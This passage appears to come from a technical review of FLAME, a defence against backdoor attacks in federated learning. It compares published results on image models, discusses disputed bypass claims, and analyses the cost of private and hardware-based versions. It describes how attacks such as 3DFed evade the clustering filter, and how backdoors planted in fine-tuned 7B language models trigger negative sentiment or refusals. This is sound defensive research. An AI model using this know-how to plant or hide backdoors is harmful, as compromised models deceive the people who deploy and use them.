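Wan and colleagues tested three attacks. Model replacement scales up the malicious updates. CerP tunes the trigger together with the model, so that a small change to the model is enough. 3DFed disguises its updates with noise and decoys, and adapts them after checking whether the server accepted earlier ones. Each BA and MA cell gives the value without a defence, then with FLAME:

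| Data | Attack | BA | MA | Attackers rejected | Honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model replacement | 99.7% → 9.6% | 98.5% → 99.0% | 100% | 31.25% |
| MNIST | CerP | 88.3% → 9.7% | 99.1% → 99.3% | 100% | 31.25% |
| MNIST | 3DFed | 77.2% → 91.4% | 99.0% → 98.7% | 0% | 56.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Model replacement | 99.7% → 8.7% | 78.3% → 84.9% | 100% | 31.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | CerP | 93.7% → 10.6% | 84.5% → 85.3% | 100% | 31.25% |
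| CIFAR-10 | 3DFed | 96.8% → 97.5% | 84.4% → 83.1% | 2.5% | 55.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Model replacement | 100% → 1.0% | 78.0% → 79.6% | 100% | 31.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | CerP | 100% → 1.2% | 78.9% → 79.6% | 100% | 31.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3DFed | 100% → 1.0% | 78.9% → 79.3% | 100% | 31.25% |

A BA of about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 means that the backdoor failed. Wan and colleagues include test images that already belong to the attacker's target class when they measure BA, so a clean model scores about 10% with ten equally common classes and about 1% with 100.

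FLAME stopped seven of the nine attacks, including 3DFed on CIFAR-100. It failed against 3DFed on the other two datasets, where the filter admitted nearly every attacker.

The round size explains the percentages in the last column. Each round had 16 honest clients, so 31.25% is five of them. Adding the four attackers makes nine rejections, which leaves 11 of the 20 clients, the minimum cluster size of $n/2+1$. In the MNIST test with 3DFed, the filter rejected nine honest clients and no attackers, again leaving 11. In the CIFAR-10 test, the average rejections also add up to nine.

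The filter in these tests evidently stopped at the first majority, as the standard HDBSCAN library does at FLAME's settings. It always rejected nine clients, and there were only four attackers, so at least five of the rejected clients were honest. Wan and colleagues criticise FLAME for excluding too many clients, but the number rejected here does not measure how well cosine distance separated attackers from honest clients, which it did perfectly in the successful cases.

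In the 2022 tests, by contrast, the filter admitted 55 Reddit users and 58 clients in the device-traffic test, above the minimum of 51. This could be chance, since merging two groups can overshoot the minimum. The original code may also have followed the more generous stability rule in FLAME's appendix rather than the library's.

Rejecting the five honest clients hardly affected FLAME's accuracy. MARS rejected no honest clients on CIFAR-10, and its MA was only 0.29 points higher than FLAME's under model replacement and 0.03 points higher under CerP. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the clients' data are still quite similar, and 11 clients seem to be enough to train the model.

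The result changes when the data is more uneven. Wan and colleagues repeated the 3DFed test on CIFAR-10 with different splits:

| $\alpha$ | BA with FLAME | MA without defence | MA with FLAME | MA with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (most uneven) | 97.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 96.7% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| 0.9 | 97.5% | 84.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| 10 (nearly IID) | 9.7% | 84.6% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

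With nearly IID data, the filter rejected every attacker and the backdoor failed. With the most uneven data, it rejected nine of the 16 honest clients and none of the attackers, so it gave no protection, and MA was 3.3 points lower than without a defence.

### Results for language models

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and planted backdoors with five attacks. For each model, they compared how often the trigger worked with and without FLAME. The figures below are averages over the five attacks. In the first task, the trigger makes the model respond with negative sentiment, and in the second, it makes the model refuse a request.

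| Model | Task | BA without defence | BA with FLAME | BA with FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Negative sentiment | 68.1% | 73.8% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Refusal | 61.3% | 59.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Negative sentiment | 33.9% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal | 56.1% | 54.6% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Negative sentiment | 23.8% | 17.2% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 31.9% | 26.2% | 0.9% |

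FLAME had almost no effect on the first two models and a modest effect on the third. The comparison doesn't include main-task accuracy (MA), so it doesn't show how much FLAME reduced it.

The other two tasks, jailbreaking and misclassification, are less informative about backdoors. Without a defence, the jailbreak succeeded on LLaMA 40% to 47% of the time when the trigger was absent and 43% to 57% when it was present. An attack that works nearly as well without its trigger has weakened the model in general, so comparing trigger rates doesn't measure how well a defence removes a backdoor. Across all four tasks, BA was higher with FLAME than without it in 28 of 60 comparisons, which is close to what one would expect from a defence that did nothing.

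The filter's decisions explain much of this, since in one of these tests it rejected mostly honest clients. Chen and colleagues argue that honest clients produce widely scattered updates when they fine-tune a language model, while attackers with a common goal produce similar ones. If that is generally true, the majority cluster will tend to form around the attackers.

The small number of clients also made this a hard test. A round of ten could include up to four attackers, and four attackers needed only two honest clients to form a majority of six.

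### Why the papers disagree

The tests differ in almost every setting that affects FLAME. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues used 100 clients in the experiment, while Wan and colleagues used 20 per round and Dao and colleagues used 10. When a round has fewer clients, each honest client has fewer neighbours with similar data, and each wrong decision affects the average more. The models' accuracies on CIFAR-10 also differed, at about 92%, 85% and 74%.

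Results also depend on how often attackers take part. Dao and colleagues point out that in some papers an attacker acts in only one round, while in others it acts in every round of a fixed period or at regular intervals. An attacker who returns can repair a backdoor that noise has damaged. Dao and colleagues also found that some attacks depend on whether the malicious clients share one dataset. They gave each attacker different data, whereas in several earlier papers all the attackers trained on the same examples.

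Mistakes in code are another source of disagreement. Dao and colleagues report that most attack code adds the trigger after normalisation, although a real attacker can only change the original image. A3FL became much weaker when they fixed an error that allowed impossible pixel values. They also found that 3DFed's code calculated the distances for DeepSight incorrectly, which made DeepSight look worse than it was. Such errors can change a result by more than the difference between two defences.

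Researchers who propose a new defence want it to beat the older ones, and have less reason to spend weeks tuning a rival's settings than their own. This applies to Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote their own versions of all the defences that FLAME beat, as much as to Wan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. A baseline can be poorly tuned without any dishonesty. For example, FLAME's noise factor needs adjusting for each task, but someone who uses FLAME as a baseline may keep the published value.

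New defences have another advantage because attackers have had years to study the old ones. 3DFed includes a component aimed at FLAME, but nobody had designed an attack against MARS before its publication. When Wan and colleagues designed an attack on MARS, it raised BA to 100% at its stronger settings. They restored protection by having MARS accept the larger of its two clusters, but this assumes an honest majority, which MARS was meant to avoid.

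The results from Dao and colleagues deserve the most weight on wrongly rejected clients, because they had no rival filter to promote and tested all the defences in one framework. They still had some interest in finding that existing defences fail, since such failures help justify a new benchmark. None of the three later papers can settle the question of final BA without confirmation that clipping and noise were switched on.

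### The dispute over claimed bypasses

In the extended version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues reply to two claims that an attack can get past FLAME. They argue that both groups of critics misunderstood the defence and that one chose its results selectively.

The first is the claim by Xu and colleagues about graph neural networks, which learn from networks such as molecules or social contacts. They had implemented only the clustering part of the defence, and they corrected the claim after talking to Nguyen and colleagues. The correction settles this part of the dispute, but it doesn't show that the complete defence would have stopped Xu and colleagues' attack, which divides a trigger among several clients.

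The second claim, about 3DFed, is still open. Its designers reported that BA with FLAME in place was 99.89% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on both MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of images with 200 classes. Nguyen and colleagues reran the attack with its designers' code, at least 50 times per setting, starting from models at several stages of training:

| Data | Training before the attack | BA in the 3DFed paper | BA in the rerun | MA in the rerun |
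|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 epochs | 99.89% | 53.9% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 epochs | – | 9.9% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 epochs | – | 9.9% | 86.9% |
| MNIST | 10 epochs | 96% | 19.1% | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 50 epochs | – | 29.2% | 99.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 epochs | 96% | 0.56% | 61.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 40 epochs | – | 0.55% | 66.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that FLAME effectively stops 3DFed on every dataset. The rerun supports this conclusion on Tiny-ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 once the model has trained for longer. It does not support it on CIFAR-10 at 200 epochs, the stage that 3DFed's designers had used, where BA still averaged 53.9%. If the attack either failed completely in each run, with a BA of about 10%, or succeeded completely, that average would mean that it succeeded in nearly half of the runs.

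The reply also says that BA falls to about the level of random guessing as the model approaches its final accuracy. This happened on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST BA rose from 19.1% to 29.2% with more training, almost three times the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The rerun shows that the 3DFed paper overstated how well its attack works against FLAME, but the reply also overstates FLAME's protection.

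The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results from Wan and colleagues also count against the reply's claim that 3DFed ignores the clustering. 3DFed can defeat the filter when the data is uneven, whether or not it was designed to.

Clipping may not help much either. Wan and colleagues measured the lengths of the updates in a round with 3DFed and found that malicious updates could be shorter than honest ones. Clipping to the median would leave such updates unchanged and shorten some of the honest ones, so the noise would have to remove the backdoor with almost no help from clipping. The rerun gives only the final BA and MA, without the filter's decisions or a comparison with the noise switched off, so it is unclear whether the noise removed the backdoor in the successful runs or the filter had already rejected the attackers.

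## Computation, memory and private aggregation

On an ordinary server, FLAME took about four minutes to process one round with 100 clients and the largest model in its tests. It spent most of that time comparing pairs of clients, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. Hiding the clients' models from the server increases the time for the same round to about six hours.

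### The cost of comparing every pair

For $n$ clients and $p$ parameters, the server computes one inner product per pair, which takes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot p$$

multiplications. The lengths of the updates add only another $np$. Plain averaging needs about $np$ additions and no comparisons. For the word-prediction model, with 20 million parameters at 4 bytes each, the costs are:

| Clients | Pairs | Multiplications for distances | Additions for plain averaging | Storage for the models |
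|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.9 billion | 0.2 billion | 0.8 GB |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 billion | 2 billion | 8 GB |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 10,000 billion | 20 billion | 80 GB |

With 100 clients, the distances take about 50 times as much arithmetic as plain averaging, and with 1,000 clients about 500 times as much.

Plain averaging also needs little memory. The server can add each model to a running total as it arrives and then delete it, so it holds about 160 MB at a time. FLAME's server has to keep every model until the filter has run, but it doesn't need all 8 GB in memory at once. An inner product is a sum over parameters, so the server can load the first million parameters of every model (400 MB for 100 clients), add their contribution to all 4,950 inner products, and move on to the next million.

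Clustering takes far less time than computing the distances, because its input for 100 clients is only 4,950 numbers, or about 20 kB. Nguyen and colleagues measured 0.005 seconds for clustering 100 clients. Computing the distances for the word-prediction model took 1.91 seconds with 10 clients and 213.30 seconds with 100. This 112-fold increase is close to the 110-fold increase in pairs. At the same rate, 1,000 clients would take about six hours per round, even without encryption.

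Better code could probably reduce this time a lot. The CIFAR-10 model is about a seventh of the size, but computing its distances for 100 clients took only 2.66 seconds, an eightieth of the time. The server therefore did about eleven times as many multiplications per second on the smaller model, which suggests that moving 8 GB of data was slower than the arithmetic.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

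A curious server might use a client's local model to work out whether a particular record was in the client's training set, or how common a certain kind of example was. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these attacks are stronger on local models than on the global model, because the server can link what it learns to a specific client. FLAME's noise doesn't protect against them, because the server adds it after seeing the local models.

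The usual remedy is secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random to the server, but the masks cancel when the server adds all the updates together.

FLAME's filter cannot work from the sum of the client updates alone. Suppose three clients each send $(1,0)$ in one round, and send $(5,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ in another. Both rounds sum to $(3,0)$, but the cosine distances between clients are all 0 in the first round and at least 1 in the second. The sum isn't enough for clipping either, because clipping needs the length of each update.

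Clipping is easier to do while keeping updates secret. Yordanov's bachelor's thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2025), reviews RoFL, a scheme in which each client proves cryptographically that the norm of its masked update is within a set limit. Yordanov notes that the proof doesn't show whether the update's direction is honest or backdoored.

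### How private FLAME works

Nguyen and colleagues designed a second version, private FLAME, that computes the distances without revealing the models. It uses secure two-party computation between two servers. Each client splits every parameter into two random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends one to each server. With arithmetic modulo 100, for example, a client could split 37 into 81 and 56, which add up to 137, or 37 modulo 100. Neither share alone reveals anything about the 37. Private FLAME itself uses 64-bit numbers.

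Adding two secret numbers is cheap because each server just adds its own shares. Multiplying them is harder. If server A holds $x_A$ and $y_A$, and server B holds $x_B$ and $y_B$, then

$$xy = x_A y_A + x_A y_B + x_B y_A + x_B y_B$$

The two middle terms combine numbers held by different servers, so the servers have to exchange masked values to compute them. The 99 billion multiplications in the distance step therefore require a lot of communication between the servers.

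The servers use garbled circuits for square roots, divisions and comparisons. One server encrypts a logic circuit gate by gate, and the other evaluates it without learning the values inside. Nguyen and colleagues built a new circuit for square roots, which both the cosine distances and the update lengths require.

The private version of FLAME replaces HDBSCAN with DBSCAN, because HDBSCAN's spanning tree takes a lot of computation to build on secret data. DBSCAN needs a radius, so the servers run it repeatedly in a binary search until one cluster has exactly $n/2+1$ members. At each step, they learn only whether a cluster has reached that size and whether the limits of the search have changed. At the end, they also learn which clients the filter admitted. There might be no radius that gives exactly $n/2+1$ members, because two large groups can merge as the radius grows and form a cluster larger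 than that.

After clipping, each server adds up its shares of the admitted models. Server B sends its total to server A, which reconstructs the average and adds the noise in plaintext. Server A therefore has access to the global model before the noise is added, but not to any local model.

### What the change of algorithm does to the filter

The private filter is slower than the original and also clusters differently. Nguyen and colleagues set DBSCAN's neighbour count to $n/2$ in the private filter, whereas their HDBSCAN setting in the original is 1. Under the standard definition, a client is then a core point only if at least half of the round's clients lie within the radius, so a thin chain of intermediate clients is no longer enough to form a cluster. However, Nguyen and colleagues describe the setting as a minimum cluster size, so their code may use it differently.

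The published percentages fit a filter that admits exactly 51 of 100 clients. Backdoor accuracy was 0% for both versions on all three datasets. The table gives the filter's decisions, worked out from those percentages, and main-task accuracy (MA):

| Data | Honest clients rejected, standard | Honest clients rejected, private | Attackers admitted, standard → private | MA, standard → private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
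| Reddit | 35 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 0 → 0 | 22.3% → 22.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 of 82 | 29 of 80 | 8 → 0 | 91.9% → 91.7% |
| Device traffic | 17 of 75 | 24 of 75 | 0 → 0 | 99.8% → 99.7% |

The private filter rejected more honest clients on Reddit and on the device traffic, but this hardly affected average accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it did better than the standard filter, catching every attacker. Stopping at 51 clients can't fully explain this, because the standard filter admitted 58 models, eight of them malicious, and removing seven would have left at least one attacker. Either DBSCAN grouped the clients differently or the two tests used different models, as the different numbers of attackers suggest.

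### Six hours per round

Nguyen and colleagues ran the two servers on a fast local network. These are the times in seconds for one round with 100 clients, first for standard FLAME and then for private FLAME:

| Step | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distances | 213.30 → 20,560.43 | 2.66 → 2,094.51 | 1.07 → 554.97 |
| Clustering | 0.005 → 253.87 | 0.005 → 253.87 | 0.005 → 253.87 |
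| Lengths, clipping and averaging | 38.82 → 1,267.35 | 5.89 → 219.85 | 1.03 → 68.12 |
| Total | 252.13 → 22,081.65 | 8.56 → 2,568.23 | 2.11 → 876.96 |

FLAME describes the slowdown from private aggregation as up to three orders of magnitude. For total runtime, it ranges from 88-fold on Reddit to 417-fold on device traffic. Clustering alone became about 50,000 times slower, but it was so fast to begin with that computing the cosine distances still takes most of the time.

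The servers also exchanged about 10,200 GB in a single Reddit round. Transferring this over their 10 Gbit/s connection would take between one and two and a half hours, depending on how evenly the traffic divides between the two directions. A connection a tenth as fast would take between 11 and 23 hours. Each client's traffic triples, from 160 MB to 480 MB per round for the Reddit model, because the client uploads two shares instead of one model and all the numbers are twice as long.

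Nguyen and colleagues consider six hours per round acceptable because phones are often offline, so the servers have to wait for them anyway. But the servers can't compare models that haven't arrived, and the next round can't start until the servers have finished. The first version of the paper gives 5,000 rounds of training for the Reddit model, so at six hours each the servers' work would take about three and a half years. Smaller settings are more practical. With 50 clients and the CIFAR-10 model, each round took just under 13 minutes.

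The privacy guarantee depends on the servers following the protocol and not pooling their shares, since pooled shares would reveal every local model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that two competing companies could run the servers, and argue that being caught cheating would damage a company's reputation.

### FLAIRS: trusted hardware instead of a second server

Li and colleagues' system, FLAIRS, avoids secure two-party computation by running FLAME on an FPGA inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that the server's owner can't look into. Before sending anything, each client requests the hardware's signed fingerprint of the circuits and software that will process its model. If the fingerprint matches the expected one, the client encrypts its model with a key that it shares only with the protected environment. The environment decrypts the models before running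 FLAME, so multiplications need no more computation than usual.

The chip computes the distances by passing updates along a chain of processing stages. The first stage keeps the first update and computes its inner product with each of the others as they pass through to the next stage. The second stage does the same with the second update, and so on down the chain. This avoids fetching the same update from main memory for every comparison.

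Li and colleagues say that the chain reduces the time to compute the distances from $O(n^2)$ to $O(n)$. The number of multiplications stays the same, so the time is linear only if the chip has room for about one stage per client. In their test on device traffic, doubling the clients from 50 to 100 increased the time from 0.45 to 2.07 seconds. That is slightly more than the fourfold increase expected from the number of pairs, so the time was no longer linear at 100 clients.

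The total times, in seconds, are much shorter than for private FLAME. The times for standard FLAME are sums of the figures published by Nguyen and colleagues:

| Data | Clients | Private FLAME | FLAIRS | Speed-up | Standard FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device traffic | 10 | 108.16 | 0.081 | 1,340 | 0.072 |
| Device traffic | 50 | 269.35 | 0.705 | 382 | 0.694 |
| Device traffic | 100 | 876.96 | 3.035 | 289 | 2.105 |
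| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 134.93 | 0.263 | 513 | 0.322 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 766.12 | 1.512 | 507 | 2.624 |

Nearly all of the speed-up comes from dropping the two-party computation. Compared with standard FLAME on an ordinary server, the chip was at most 1.7 times as fast, and on device traffic it was slower. Its main benefit is that it adds privacy while running at about the same speed as standard FLAME. The times include the calculation and the transfer of data to the chip, but not checking fingerprints or decrypting models. Li and colleagues give no results for the Reddit model, where private FLAME is slowest.

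FLAIRS needs only one server, and that server may try to deviate from the protocol. In exchange, clients have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the chip and denial-of-service attacks.

### Protecting FLAME against malicious servers

Yordanov keeps the cryptographic approach but drops the assumption that the servers follow the protocol. The thesis uses an existing protocol, SPDZ2k, in which every secret number $x$ has a tag $\alpha x$. Neither server knows the key $\alpha$. A server that adds an error $e$ to its share also has to add $\alpha e$ to the tag, or the other server will detect the change.

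In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, a cheating server could guess $\alpha e$ correctly half the time if $e = 2^{63}$, because the product is 0 when $\alpha$ is even and $2^{63}$ when it is odd. SPDZ2k adds 64 extra bits to the calculation, which reduces the chance of a correct guess to about one in $2^{64}$.

Yordanov ran the protocol on a single workstation with a simulated network between the servers. For models with 100,000 parameters, the results were:

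| Clients | Total time | Time for cosine distances | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.40 s | 1.45 s | 0.38 GB |
| 30 | 24.25 s | 14.80 s | 3.05 GB |
| 50 | 55.01 s | 41.09 s | 8.29 GB |

The 55 seconds can't be compared directly with private FLAME's 13 minutes for 50 clients, because the CIFAR-10 model in the FLAME test is 27 times as large. Yordanov's times also leave out most of the preparation. SPDZ2k uses random numbers that the servers must generate together beforehand, which is the most demanding part of the protocol, and the thesis counts only those for FLAME's noise. Even without the rest of the preparation, scaling the measured time to 100 clients and 20 million parameters gives about nine hours for the distances alone. With 300,000 parameters, the workstation could handle only 10 clients.

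The data sent for the distances is almost exactly proportional to $n^2$ rather than $n(n-1)/2$, which suggests that the code compares every pair twice and each client with itself. If so, computing each distance once would be an easy way to halve the largest overhead, though it would still grow quadratically.

Yordanov also tried a "leaky" version that reveals the update lengths and cosine distances to the servers and hides only the models. It saved less than two seconds with 50 clients, because the servers still had to compute the distances securely before revealing them. The leak is serious because lengths and angles together determine how all the updates lie relative to one another. If a server colluded with one client, it would also know how closely every other client's update matched that client's. Yordanov concludes that the time saved doesn't justify the leak.

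The thesis doesn't test whether this version still stops backdoors. This version clusters with DBSCAN, as private FLAME does, and also changes how the noise is generated. Gaussian numbers are awkward to generate securely, so the servers add twelve random numbers between 0 and 1 and subtract 6. The result is close to Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, but always lies between −6 and 6. This limit seems unlikely to matter much for removing backdoors, though Yordanov leaves a formal privacy analysis to future work.

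### Avoiding the pairwise comparisons

Other private defences from 2025 take less time and send less data because they compare less. AlphaFL, which Yordanov built on, checks the magnitude of each update but not its direction, so this check can't detect a backdoored update of ordinary magnitude. On the same workstation with 40 clients, AlphaFL took 8.76 seconds and sent 0.15 GB, compared with 38.71 seconds and 5.36 GB for Yordanov's version of FLAME.

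Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, still use cosines but compare each update with a single reference direction. For 100 clients, this takes 100 inner products instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of clients. Compressing the updates first also reduces the computation for each inner product. The protocol still needs two servers. One holds the masked updates, and the other has the key to the encrypted masks and learns each update's length and its cosine with the reference.

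Comparing each update only with a single reference direction avoids quadratic scaling, but the resulting cosines can't replace FLAME's table of distances between updates. Two updates that are each 60 degrees from the reference both have a cosine of 0.5 with it, whether they point in the same direction or are 120 degrees apart. A filter that uses only these cosines therefore can't find a majority cluster, and it relies on a reference direction that attackers haven't corrupted.

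*EBS-CFL* (2025) removes the second server instead. It hides both the clients' gradients and their group membership from a single server, and compresses the data to limit overhead. Its clusters let groups of clients with different data train separate models, which is not what FLAME uses clustering for. Its defence against malicious clients adapts FLTrust, an earlier method that, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, requires the server to have its own small set of trustworthy data.
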